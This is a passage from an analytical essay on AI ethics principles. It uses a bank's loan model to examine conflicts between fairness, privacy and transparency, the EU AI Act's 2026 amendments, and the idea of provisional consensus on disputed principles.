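A later paper, *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025), reports that the effect varies between datasets, and that private training can widen the gap between groups on one measure of performance but not on another. An earlier study had suggested that developers could avoid the problem by choosing settings, such as the learning rate, specifically for private training. Demelius and colleagues found that this did not reliably remove the gap, although it could produce a better compromise between fairness and performance.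 Trying many settings also leaks some information about the training data.

An experiment by Pannekoek and Spigler, whose results Watson reproduces, is more encouraging. They trained networks on income data with a strict ε of 0.1. Adding a fairness constraint to private training reduced the gap in selection rates between groups from 13.6 to 4.8 points and lowered accuracy by only about one point. But equal selection rates are just one conception of fairness, and a network can select two groups equally often while making far more mistakes about one of them.

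Privacy protection can be unequal. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) cites one study in which fairness methods widened the differences between groups in how much models leaked about them, and another in which private training narrowed those differences. Private training could therefore reduce leakage about group C while increasing the model's errors on it. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) observes that researchers have often treated fairness and privacy as a strict trade-off, but that the effect of common fairness methods on leakage from subgroups is still poorly understood. The bank's privacy rule requires differential privacy only for published statistics, so the bank can train its loan model with and without it and compare the error rates for group C before promising more.

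### Explanations, trade secrets and logs

An explanation of one person's refusal can reveal something about other people. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), the first extensive study of this problem, examined whether an attacker could use explanations to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference). *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that being in the training data of a model that detects a disease suggests that the person has the disease. Being in the bank's training data would show that someone had borrowed from it.

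Companies can make such attacks harder by limiting how often anyone may query the model. But the attack in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) succeeded without any queries, using only a collection of counterfactual explanations, like the changes listed in the bank's refusal letters. To make these explanations realistic, some methods copy values from the records of real people who received the better decision, and one returns such a record unchanged. A cluster of explanations around a certain profile therefore suggests that the model was trained on the record of someone with that profile.

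The bank's letters are safer because its staff produce them by changing the applicant's own figures and running the model again. They may not be completely safe, since Babaei and colleagues also attacked explanations made by altering the applicant's values. Private training would give more protection, and *Explanations Leak* (2026) finds that it need not make explanations worse. But it could make the model less accurate for group C, so resolving the conflict between transparency and privacy might create one between privacy and fairness.

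Trade secrets raise a different issue because they protect a commercial interest, not one of the four principles. The Nuffield Foundation report gives a hypothetical example of defendants who cannot challenge a risk score because the company that produced it keeps the method secret. One solution, from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, is to show the secret to a regulator or court first.

However, even a short letter reveals part of the formula. The woman the bank refused learns that owing €4,000 less or earning €8,000 more would have been just enough for approval. She can infer that the model gives a euro of debt twice the weight of a euro of income, and a competitor who collected several such letters could reconstruct most of a model this simple. This harms the bank, but the harm is small compared with leaving her unable to correct or contest the decision.

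The conflict between logs and deletion is harder to avoid. To investigate a lending agent, the bank needs something like the full record that Darapaneni and colleagues recommend, including the data the agent saw. If an applicant asks the bank to delete her data, it may no longer be able to show why the agent refused her unless it keeps a log containing the information she wanted deleted. No technique fully solves this, because the log is useful as evidence only if it contains that information. But the bank doesn't need the evidence forever, so it could store the log apart from its training data until the period for complaints has passed, then delete the personal details and keep only the reasons and totals.

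### Using sensitive data to find discrimination

The bank can't compare refusals between ethnic groups unless it knows applicants' ethnic origin. The GDPR counts this among its special categories of personal data, along with health, religion and political opinions. It forbids organisations to process such data unless an exception applies. Sex is not on the list, so comparing refusals between men and women does not raise the same difficulty.

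The AI Act originally dealt with this conflict in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank that bought its loan model was not the provider, so it could not rely on this permission, even if its own choice of cut-off or customers had caused the bias.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. They must all meet six conditions:

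- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
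- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The European Commission had proposed the wider permission in 2025 "with the appropriate safeguards". The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the test of strict necessity and define the scope clearly. The final text largely does so. The newly included organisations may use the data only to look for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a does not require them to look for such bias.

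Two of the conditions will be awkward for the bank. If no other party may see individual records, the bank can't send them to an outside auditor, who will probably have to work from counts. The bank may also correct a bias in March and find that a recession or a new version of the model has brought it back by September. If the bank has deleted the data by then, it will have to ask applicants for their ethnic origin again.

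Still, Article 4a is a good example of what Richardson meant by specifying a norm. Lawmakers rewrote the duty of privacy to specify who may use the data, for what purpose, how and until when, rather than ranking fairness above privacy. The new wording reduces the need for judgment, but somebody still has to decide what is "strictly necessary".

### Ways of deciding

A fixed order of priority would avoid that judgment but lead to extreme results. If the bank always put privacy before fairness, it would publish nothing, because any ε it chose could be made smaller. If it always put fairness first, it would have to open every customer's file whenever this might reveal one more wrongful refusal. Fixed priorities suit narrow prohibitions better, such as never selling data about applicants' ethnic origin.

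The bank could instead weigh the principles in each case, perhaps by pricing each wrongful refusal and each loss of privacy. The Nuffield Foundation report accepts cost-benefit analysis as a source of information but warns against letting it settle the question. Numbers can hide controversial value judgments, and putting a price on something can change how people see it. The report recommends public deliberation, in which experts and moderators guide small groups of citizens through the arguments until they reach a trade-off that is at least publicly defensible. That process would be excessive for one bank's quarterly audit, but it could help a regulator choose an ε for every bank in the country.

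Courts often use a proportionality test. They usually ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining harm. The European Union used similar reasoning in the preamble to the 2026 regulation to defend a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Lawmakers argued that it protects other people's rights and that they had tailored it closely, for instance by limiting it to realistic images of identifiable people. They then stated that the restrictions were proportionate without explaining how they had weighed the two sides. Few people would dispute that conclusion, but a closer case would depend on how the two sides were weighed.

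In *A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI*, Andes, Lau and colleagues (2024) propose a more direct method, based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several basic duties, each of which counts unless a stronger one outweighs it. When duties conflict, people reflect on the case, recognise which duty seems stronger, and act on it. Andes and colleagues apply this to a proposal for street lamps with microphones and face recognition, which could detect gunshots and identify criminals. They judge that the duty to respect people's choices about their own information outweighs the duty to benefit others in this case, so nobody should install the lamps.

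Someone who lives on a street with frequent shootings might judge differently. Andes and colleagues reply that some disagreement may be impossible to eliminate, and that their method at least shows people what they disagree about. That is reasonable, but the example also overlooks the option of a lamp that listens for gunshots without recording speech or faces, which would keep part of the benefit and avoid most of the intrusion. People who weigh two duties too early may miss such an option.

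None of these methods can derive the right balance from the principles alone. Blanchard, Thomas and colleagues (2024) make this point about military AI in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, and add that official guidance often leaves the hardest choices to practitioners who may lack expertise in ethics. The bank would make the same mistake if it told its data analysts to "balance fairness and privacy" and left them to choose ε.

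### Two methods applied to the audit

Suppose campaigners ask the bank to publish the exact count of wrongful refusals in group C every quarter. Under a proportionality test, finding discrimination is a legitimate aim. The exact count can help achieve it, but the version with ε = 0.1 cannot, because it raises so many false alarms. The proposal still fails the next step, because a less intrusive measure would work as well. The risk team can compare exact counts privately, and the regulator can check them.

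On the Rossian method, the bank has a duty of justice to creditworthy people in group C and a duty to respect the privacy of the 80 applicants. A wrongful refusal can leave someone without a car and then without a job. The figure "10 of 80" would expose an applicant only in unusual circumstances, such as the correction to one woman's file. Many people would therefore judge that the duty of justice is stronger here and that the bank should publish the count.

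Both methods require the bank to carry out an accurate audit, but they lead to different conclusions about publishing the exact results. This is because only the proportionality test requires a search for alternatives before any weighing. Ross's theory allows such a search, and a Rossian who made one would probably also prefer the private comparison.

If no good alternative existed, the methods would converge for another reason. Suppose the regulator had no staff to check the counts and the bank had lied about such figures before. Publication might then be necessary, and at the last step of the proportionality test the risk team would have to judge, as a Rossian would, whether fairness to the group matters more here than the risk to its members. Neither method provides a way to calculate the answer. The proportionality test is still the better procedure for the bank because it requires the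 risk team to look for another solution first and to leave a record that others can check.

The result might be this rule:

> Every three months, the risk team must compare exact counts for all groups and show them to the regulator. Once a year, the bank must publish the rate for each group, with noise at ε = 0.5 and a stated margin of error. Its other statistics for that year must share the remaining 0.5.

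With 320 creditworthy applicants from group C in a year, the noise would have a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, about half the sampling error. The public would get a useful figure after one year instead of two and a half, and customers would keep the protection the bank promised them. But the bank would have to add more noise to its other statistics or publish fewer of them.

### Unstable, or only not absolute?

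A principle that sometimes gives way in a conflict may be stable but not absolute. Beauchamp and Childress accepted from the start that their four principles were not absolute. Conflict makes a specification unstable if people who accept it reach incompatible decisions in similar cases and have no agreed way to choose between them. This could easily happen at the bank, where one risk team might publish the exact count for group C and the next might refuse, each citing a principle in its defence. The specification would then fail the test of consistency across cases. The annual rule removes that inconsistency without making either fairness or privacy absolute.

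A principle that gives way to a stronger one still imposes duties, so a sceptic would be wrong to say that it does not really require anything. When the bank collects data on ethnic origin for the sake of fairness, privacy still requires it to restrict access, use the data for nothing else and delete them afterwards. A bank that kept the data indefinitely and used them for marketing would have abandoned privacy altogether, and its critics could identify the duties it had breached.

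True dilemmas make agreement harder than practical ones do, because some people will always object on principle, whether the bank chooses calibration or equal error rates. A compromise on a practical dilemma is less likely to last, because it loses its justification when someone finds a better method. If the bank accepts lower accuracy for group C in return for private training, it should record what kind of method would make that sacrifice unnecessary and check every year whether one has become available.

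## Adopting principles whose meaning is still disputed

Every rule the bank has written rests on a choice that somebody rejects. The consumer group still wants equal error rates, and some customers still want the bank to ask before it uses their payment histories. The bank could wait until people agree on what fairness and privacy require. Or it could act on the principles now and expect to change its rules later, which would mean treating the present agreement on AI principles as a provisional consensus. The argument for acting now has four premises:

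1. Decisions about AI cannot wait.
2. The deep disagreement about what the principles mean will not end soon.
3. People already agree on enough to act.
4. They can revise whatever they adopt.

Therefore, people should adopt the present consensus as a basis for action and expect to revise it.

The argument also holds only if a shared but disputed standard is better than none. It usually is, because without one each bank would apply whichever interpretation suited it. But variety also has some value, because if every bank adopts the same mistaken rule, an applicant harmed by it cannot try another bank.

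### Urgency and deadlock

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, defend a strategy like this for AI policy. They argue that people can set aside a theoretical disagreement when it looks intractable and both sides share an urgent practical problem. They were writing about the split between researchers who worry about AI's near-term harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about far more powerful systems in the long term. Both camps might support rules on publishing research that criminals could misuse, for example, although one is thinking of fraud and disinformation and the other of catastrophe. The two conditions don't depend on that split, so people who disagree about what fairness means can use them too.

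Stix and Maas support their case with three episodes from the history of technology. In 2003 a public quarrel between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left nanotechnology with an oversimplified image, and the field missed a chance to engage politicians in its responsible development. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists who opposed defences against nuclear missiles in the 1950s and 1960s also succeeded. They kept to concrete policy goals, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three hand-picked cases can't show that unity caused the successes, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Still, both successful groups agreed on specific measures,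 not only on values.

A bank decides on loans every day, so if it postpones a fairness rule, applicants keep getting the treatment they get now. Decisions about the loan model therefore cannot wait, whereas the bank could do without a new lending agent for another year. Stix and Maas admit that they assume AI policy is urgent and that others may dispute this. Anyone selling an AI system has a reason to call decisions about it urgent.

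Whether a disagreement is intractable also varies by case. The dispute between calibration and equal error rates will last, because no research can remove the mathematical conflict between them. But the bank's staff may also disagree about why the model wrongly refuses so many people in group A, and the risk team could settle that in a few months by buying better data. Stix and Maas warn that people who settle early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led them all to a better one. The bank should therefore first identify which disagreements evidence could settle, and for those it should commission a study and set a deadline instead of negotiating a compromise.

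### Agreeing on what to do

The idea behind Stix and Maas's proposal comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he described how people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Two judges might both order an employer to take back a dismissed worker because a statute forbids the dismissal. One thinks the statute protects a basic right and the other thinks it makes workplaces more productive, but neither has to persuade the other. On Sunstein's account, people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. He thought this helps keep a society stable and lets people with different convictions show each other respect.

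Sunstein later distinguished two kinds of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007). People writing a constitution can agree on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about particular cases, and people living under one can agree on particular practices while disagreeing about the theory. The published AI principles are agreements on abstract phrases. They might help a parliament set up a regulator, but the bank's risk team needs agreement on practices.

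The bank can look for it by listing possible actions and asking each side for its reasons:

| Action | The analysts | The consumer group |
|---|---|---|
| Count wrongful refusals in each group | Accept: a gap may reveal missing data | Accept: a gap is unfair in itself |
| Let applicants correct their records | Accept: predictions improve | Accept: people should be able to answer what others say about them |
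| Never close a gap by refusing more creditworthy people | Accept: it loses money | Accept: it helps no borrower |
| Lend to riskier applicants in group A only | Reject: equal risk deserves equal treatment | Accept: more creditworthy people get loans |

The two sides agree on enough to adopt the first three actions today, but they do not agree on the last. This partly answers a common objection, which Mittelstadt shares, that agreement on principles will end as soon as anyone specifies them. Agreement may last on some points and not others, and the bank can find out which points those are.

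If agreement breaks down on every point, the strategy fails because only a word is left to adopt. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome. A vague principle makes the matter look settled, so people stop arguing about it, yet nobody does anything differently. Their example is a declaration that developers should ensure responsible AI development, which they contrast with a certification scheme that names the safety tests a product must pass. Their objection therefore defeats any provisional consensus on wording alone.

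As Stix and Maas acknowledge, even a practical agreement may be brittle, because nobody has worked out where it ends. Suppose the bank counts wrongful refusals and finds a gap of seven points. The analysts ask for more data, and the consumer group asks for a different cut-off. The two sides always had different reasons for counting, but this didn't matter until there was a result to act on. Before counting, the bank should ask both sides what they would want it to do about a large gap.

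### Agreeing on principle

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), Rawls wanted a deeper kind of agreement. He assumed that people in a free society will always hold different religious and philosophical views, but he thought they could still share a conception of justice for their political institutions if each could endorse it from their own outlook. For example, one citizen might support religious liberty because she believes God wants free worship, and another because he thinks such liberty makes people happier.

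For Rawls, these reasons have to be moral. If people accept an arrangement only because it serves their interests, they have a "mere modus vivendi", a truce that depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". He gave the example of Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who might tolerate each other while neither could win but would stop once either became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, people keep to the agreement even when the balance of power changes.

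Sunstein and Rawls therefore differ about what people agree on and how much depends on their agreement. Sunstein's judges need only a result and a modest reason, and they can decide the next case differently. Rawls's citizens share principles for the basic institutions of their society, and he expects those principles to last for generations. The bank and the consumer group can start with an agreement of Sunstein's kind, but whether it lasts will depend partly on whether it becomes more like Rawls's. If a government halved the regulator's budget, a bank that audited its model only to avoid fines would have no reason to continue. Rawls thought that people who first accepted an arrangement out of prudence could, over time, come to value it for its own sake.

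Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the present agreement on AI principles is not yet a real consensus. An overlapping consensus allows people to accept the same principle for different reasons, but he sees a problem in their disagreement about what the principles mean and whom they apply to. He thinks a real consensus would need to include people from many cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep its support after people had seen the principles at work. Few of the published documents have been tested on the last of these requirements.

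### Fair ways to choose

The bank has to use some cut-off tomorrow morning, and if the two sides can't agree to change the present one, the analysts win by default. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, considers how people could choose principles fairly when they don't agree about morality. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to convince everybody else with evidence and reason, so building that theory into powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who don't accept it.

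His first proposal is to look for principles that already have support across cultures, and he thinks human rights are the best candidates. People defend them drawing on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But rights against harm have wide support and give little guidance, while rights to receive things, such as health care, would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights forbid the bank to refuse people because of their ethnic origin, but they do not determine a cut-off.

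Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. He suggests that they would want AI to be safe, would probably want people to keep some control over it, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. The veil can be tried on the earlier loan example, in which 1,000 people from each of two groups apply:

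| Policy | Creditworthy people refused | Borrowers who default | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for both groups | 150 | 150 | None |
| Lend to 80 more people in group A | 94 | 174 | €16,000 |
| Refuse 80 more people in group B | 214 | 134 | €16,000 |

Refusing more people in group B prevents 16 defaults but turns away 64 people who would have repaid. Someone behind the veil would want this only if they thought a default was at least four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Lending to more people in group A gives loans to 56 more people who will repay but leads to 24 more defaults, which appeals to anyone who thinks a default is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. But a person who cared only about their own chances would then want the same extra lending in group B, which would again mean a single cut-off for both groups. Only someone who gave priority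 to the worse-off group would have a reason to favour group A. The veil makes the choice clearer, but people behind it could still disagree.

The remaining proposal is to combine people's views, either by adding up their preferences or by discussion and voting. Gabriel points out that voting can make a decision legitimate as well as justified, because people have actively endorsed it. He also notes a mathematical obstacle that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century and Kenneth Arrow later generalised. Suppose three parties rank three policies for the bank:

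| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | One cut-off | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates |
| Consumer group | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates | One cut-off |
| Neighbourhood association | Equal selection rates | One cut-off | Equal error rates |

By two votes to one, the three voters prefer one cut-off to equal error rates, equal error rates to equal selection rates, and equal selection rates to one cut-off. Each policy loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options avoids all such problems while meeting a few mild conditions.

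Voting can still be useful, but the bank can't leave the choice to a vote and claim that the result is simply what people want. A regulator could make the choice after a public consultation, with the order of the questions fixed in advance, so that people on the losing side would at least know how the decision was reached. Gabriel adds that a good process must be able to correct widespread moral error, since people in the past accepted serious injustices without noticing them.

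### Who interprets the words

Vague wording gives an advantage to whoever interprets it first. If a bank's rule forbids "unreasonable" disadvantage, the bank's staff first decide what is unreasonable, and an applicant who disagrees has to find the time and money to challenge them. Critics of a provisional consensus can fairly object that it lets the most powerful party decide what the disputed words mean.

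Rawls argues in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* that because citizens with different outlooks support a political conception of justice, it is not merely something the dominant group has tailored to justify the results it favours. That may be a good defence of how people justify a principle, but it doesn't help much with how they apply it. Everyone at a bank's annual meeting might sincerely endorse fairness, but the head of lending would still decide what it means for loan applications.

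The objection does not defeat the strategy, because refusing to adopt any principle would leave the bank with even more discretion. But it does show that people must agree on who will interpret the words as well as on the words themselves. Courts in many countries interpret an ambiguous term in a consumer contract against the business that drafted it. An ombudsman could treat the bank's rules the same way, which would give the bank a reason to write them clearly.

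### Treating a principle as a hypothesis

Even with a fair interpreter, the bank may find that a principle doesn't suit a new problem. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina think this is how values normally change. Van de Poel's summary of their work, *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022), draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey, who saw general values as hypotheses that people bring from earlier experience to new situations. These values help people notice what matters, judge it, think of things to do, and tell whether they have solved the problem. When people's immediate reaction to a situation conflicts with their existing values, they start to inquire, and the inquiry may change those values.

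The change can be local. When some people began wearing Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, others felt uncomfortable at dinner even if the camera was off. The usual idea of privacy as control over information did not cover this discomfort, so people developed narrower ideas about privacy in shared spaces. The general idea stayed the same. Sometimes a change spreads, as when people found that they could lose their jobs over old photographs online and began to demand a right to be forgotten. Sometimes a new value emerges, as sustainability did from the 1980s.

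Van de Poel gives explainability as an example from AI, a value that people articulated because machine learning is opaque. He rightly calls it only "somewhat" new, because American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The example also fits the bank, whose staff might start from the hypothesis that publishing a formula makes lending transparent. They then meet an applicant who has read the formula and still can't tell what to correct, so they conclude that transparency also requires an explanation of her own case. Van de Poel suggests that engineers could design AI systems so that later users can adjust them to new values.

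However, testing a value is harder than testing a scientific hypothesis, because people use their values to judge whether a moral problem is solved, while a thermometer gives the same reading whatever the scientist hopes. If complaints stop, the bank might decide that its explanations work, when applicants have only given up complaining.

Philosophers can test values with a method called wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed from Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, describes it as a search for coherence among moral principles, considered judgments about cases, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. People first discard judgments made in haste or out of self-interest. They then look for principles that fit the remaining judgments, compare both with the background theories, and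 revise whichever of the three seems weakest.

The bank's review committee could use this method on the recent immigrant whose good payment record is in another country. The committee judges that refusing her was wrong, but its principle is that people with the same estimated risk should get the same treatment, and the model rated her high-risk. The committee then looks for outside evidence. If immigrants with good foreign records repay as reliably as anyone else, it should keep its judgment and amend the principle to require the bank to look for available records before estimating risk. If foreign records don't predict repayment, the committee may have to accept that the refusal was reasonable, even if it felt harsh.

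Critics say this method only makes people's prejudices consistent. Brophy replies that the background theories need support independent of the judgments they test, and the repayment figures meet that condition. Another objection is that different people can reach different equilibria. Brophy answers that people can compare these as scientists compare theories, by scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. Such comparisons would eliminate some views, but the analysts and the consumer group both have coherent positions that respect the evidence, so the method may not settle their disagreement.

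Developers use written principles, sometimes called a constitution, to train language models. Brophy argues that they should revise these principles in response to hard cases, as well as using them to correct the model. The bank can revise its rules in the same way.

### Knowing whether a revision is an improvement

People who disagree about what fairness is have no obvious way to tell whether a revised rule is fairer than the old one. In *Metaethical perspectives on "benchmarking" AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical an AI system is. One of their examples is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A manufacturer could train its cars to match the players' answers, score highly, and advertise them as the most ethical cars on the market. But the score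 would measure only how closely the cars followed the players' average opinion, which may differ from what a car ought to do.

LaCroix and Luccioni give two main reasons why a better test would not help. First, a benchmark needs correct answers, so anyone who builds one for ethics assumes moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever people think of them. Philosophers have long disputed that view. Second, even if moral facts exist, the world contains too many rare situations for any set of test cases to cover.

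The point about realism shows that the builders of such benchmarks assume a disputed theory, but not that a benchmark is impossible, since realism might be true. The point about rare situations also applies to driving tests, which are useful even though passing one doesn't prove that someone will always drive safely. LaCroix and Luccioni make a stronger case when they advise researchers to ask which values a system reflects, and whose they are, instead of whether the system is ethical.

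The bank can revise its rules without an overall moral score. Suppose better data reduce wrongful refusals in group A from 100 to 44, while the model catches as many defaulters as before and its scores stay calibrated. The analysts and the consumer group would both call that an improvement by their own standards. If the bank instead lent to riskier people in group A alone, only the consumer group would call the change an improvement. The lack of an overall score therefore does not rule out a provisional consensus, but the bank has to report each change under every disputed conception of fairness rather than just announce that lending has become fairer.

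### What it costs to keep a rule provisional

A temporary rule can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A bank's staff get used to it, a supplier builds it into software, and the bank's lawyers defend it in court. Stix and Maas say that agreements of this kind are a stopgap and that deeper debate has to follow, but people who have a workable rule may feel little need for that debate.

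A lending rule can also keep a bank from collecting the evidence that would show the rule was wrong. The bank has no repayment records for the people it refused, who are the ones the rule might have harmed. To get that evidence, it has to lend to some of them. Suppose a model refuses 3,000 applicants in a year, half of whom would default. If the bank lends to 150 of them at random, it can estimate the share who would have repaid to within about eight percentage points. At €1,000 earned on each good loan and €3,000 lost on each bad one, this would cost about €150,000. It would also leave about 75 people with a default on their records, so the bank should make these loans small and treat missed payments leniently.

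The rule might say:

> This rule ends two years after the board adopts it, unless the board renews it and publishes its reasons. Each year the bank must lend to 5% of the people the model would refuse, chosen at random, and report to the regulator how many repay. If the rule ends without a replacement, the bank may not use the model to refuse anyone.

The last sentence prevents the bank from escaping the rule by letting it expire, which gives the bank a strong reason to hold the review on time. The danger that a provisional rule will become entrenched is therefore a reason to write such terms in advance, but not usually a reason to reject the rule.

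The case for acting provisionally assumes that people can revise whatever they adopt, so it fails where a mistake would be irreversible. The bank can change a cut-off next year, but it can't take back a statistic that it published with too little noise, and someone may later find a new way to identify the people behind it. A promise to review the privacy rule doesn't protect those people. In such cases, the bank should follow the strictest conception of privacy that its critics reasonably defend, or not publish at all.

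### If the disagreement never ends

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing... quilt*, think people may never agree on what fairness means. The word "provisional" may therefore mislead, since it suggests that people are waiting for such agreement. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up with a single ethics. Some people think a fair share is an equal one, while others think it should depend on need, effort or social rank, and more education does not seem to remove these differences. In their view, societies hold together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep disagreements from turning into destructive conflict.

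Leibo and colleagues were criticising attempts to align AI with one set of human values, not the case for a provisional consensus. That case can still hold despite their objection, because it requires only that the disagreement will not end soon. But if they are right, the purpose of a review changes. The bank's committee should ask whether people who understand fairness differently can still live with its rule, rather than whether the rule has come closer to the true meaning of fairness.

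Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems should have more information about their context, that communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, that these norms should keep adapting, and that several overlapping authorities should share the decisions. Sharing authority suits lending, where the bank, the regulator, an ombudsman and the courts can correct one another. Letting communities choose their own norms suits it less well, because two people with identical finances could get different loan decisions if their districts chose different fairness criteria. Leibo and colleagues would let society as a whole limit local choices, and a lender would need such a limit.

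They accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, but they largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, arguing that standards of evidence vary between cultures. This goes too far for a bank, because whether a borrower missed a payment is a matter of fact, even if people can reasonably differ about how much it should count against her.

A more serious difficulty is that a rule can be stable and unjust. Leibo and colleagues note that an arrangement may last because of coercion, inertia or the interests of powerful people. They deny that their view is relativism, arguing that researchers can rigorously study which institutions prevent conflict from escalating. But an injustice that causes no conflict would not show up in such a study. If the bank's committee hears no complaints about the model, it should telephone a random sample of the people the bank refused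 and ask why they didn't complain.

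## Writing the principles into law and revising them

After two years, the bank's board can renew its rule or let it lapse. Governments, international bodies and AI companies have had to make similar decisions about their own texts, often before anyone had much experience of applying them. Their revisions show how durable such specifications are in practice. Several of the best-known texts on AI have changed since 2024, but it is not always clear whether the changes were made because of lessons learned or because a commitment was given up.

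### The OECD's revision of 2024

Governments adopted the OECD's AI principles in May 2019 as a recommendation, and told the responsible committee to report on them within five years. In May 2024 ministers adopted a revised version. The main reason they gave was the arrival of generative AI, which had barely existed as a product in 2019. All five principles survived, and most of the changes were additions:

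| Principle | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | One of a list of values to respect | The same list, with a new passage on misinformation that AI amplifies |
| Privacy | One of the same list of values | Also named in the principle's heading |
| Transparency | People whom a decision harms can challenge it, using plain information about the factors and logic | Also covers a system's capabilities and limitations and, where feasible and useful, the sources of its data |
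| Accountability | Organisations answer for the proper functioning of their systems | Also requires traceability and risk management, which the 2019 text had put under safety |

This was close to an ideal revision, since it came on schedule and for a stated reason, and removed nothing important. But it was also easy, because a recommendation carries no penalties and so no company had much to lose from the new wording. Neither version defines fairness, and a bank that satisfied the first could probably have satisfied the second without changing its loan model.

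### The AI Act before and after July 2026

The EU's AI Act carries penalties. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to begin two years later. By then each member state needed authorities to enforce them. Companies also expected technical standards, because a company can show that it has complied by following an approved European standard.

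Both were late. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of product-testing companies, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties for uses such as credit scoring begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Members of the European Parliament replaced this conditional start with fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

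Parliament adopted that position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In June it approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Opposition had hardly grown, but far more members abstained. The amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

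| Part of the Act | Original version | After Regulation 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not on the list of bans | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
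| Staff knowledge of AI | Organisations must do their best to ensure a sufficient level | Organisations must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
| Sensitive data for finding bias | Providers of high-risk systems may use it | Organisations that use such systems, and those behind other AI systems, may use it too |
| Public register of systems whose providers judge them not to be high-risk | Fuller entry | Shorter entry |
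| AI in machinery | The Act's own high-risk duties | Machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements |

The rest of the Act mostly stayed in place. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the regulation did not suspend the earlier bans or the duties on general-purpose models, and most transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems were already generating images, sound or text got four more months to mark that output as artificial.

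The delay could keep some bank models outside the high-risk duties for much longer than sixteen months. The duties apply to a model already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. The original Act included this exemption, but the cut-off is now sixteen months later, as are the duties. A bank could launch a loan model in November 2027 and stay outside these duties for years by not significantly changing its design. If the bank built the model itself, it may already collect applicants' ethnic origin to look for bias, provided it meets the strict conditions, but the duty to look for bias begins only in December 2027.

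### Whether the delay solved anything

The regulation's preamble justifies the delay by the lack of standards and enforcement authorities. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that these reasons are not equally good. Standards are voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways. Enforcement authorities are legally necessary, but the member states were responsible for setting them up, so the governments that approved the delay had caused a good part of it themselves.

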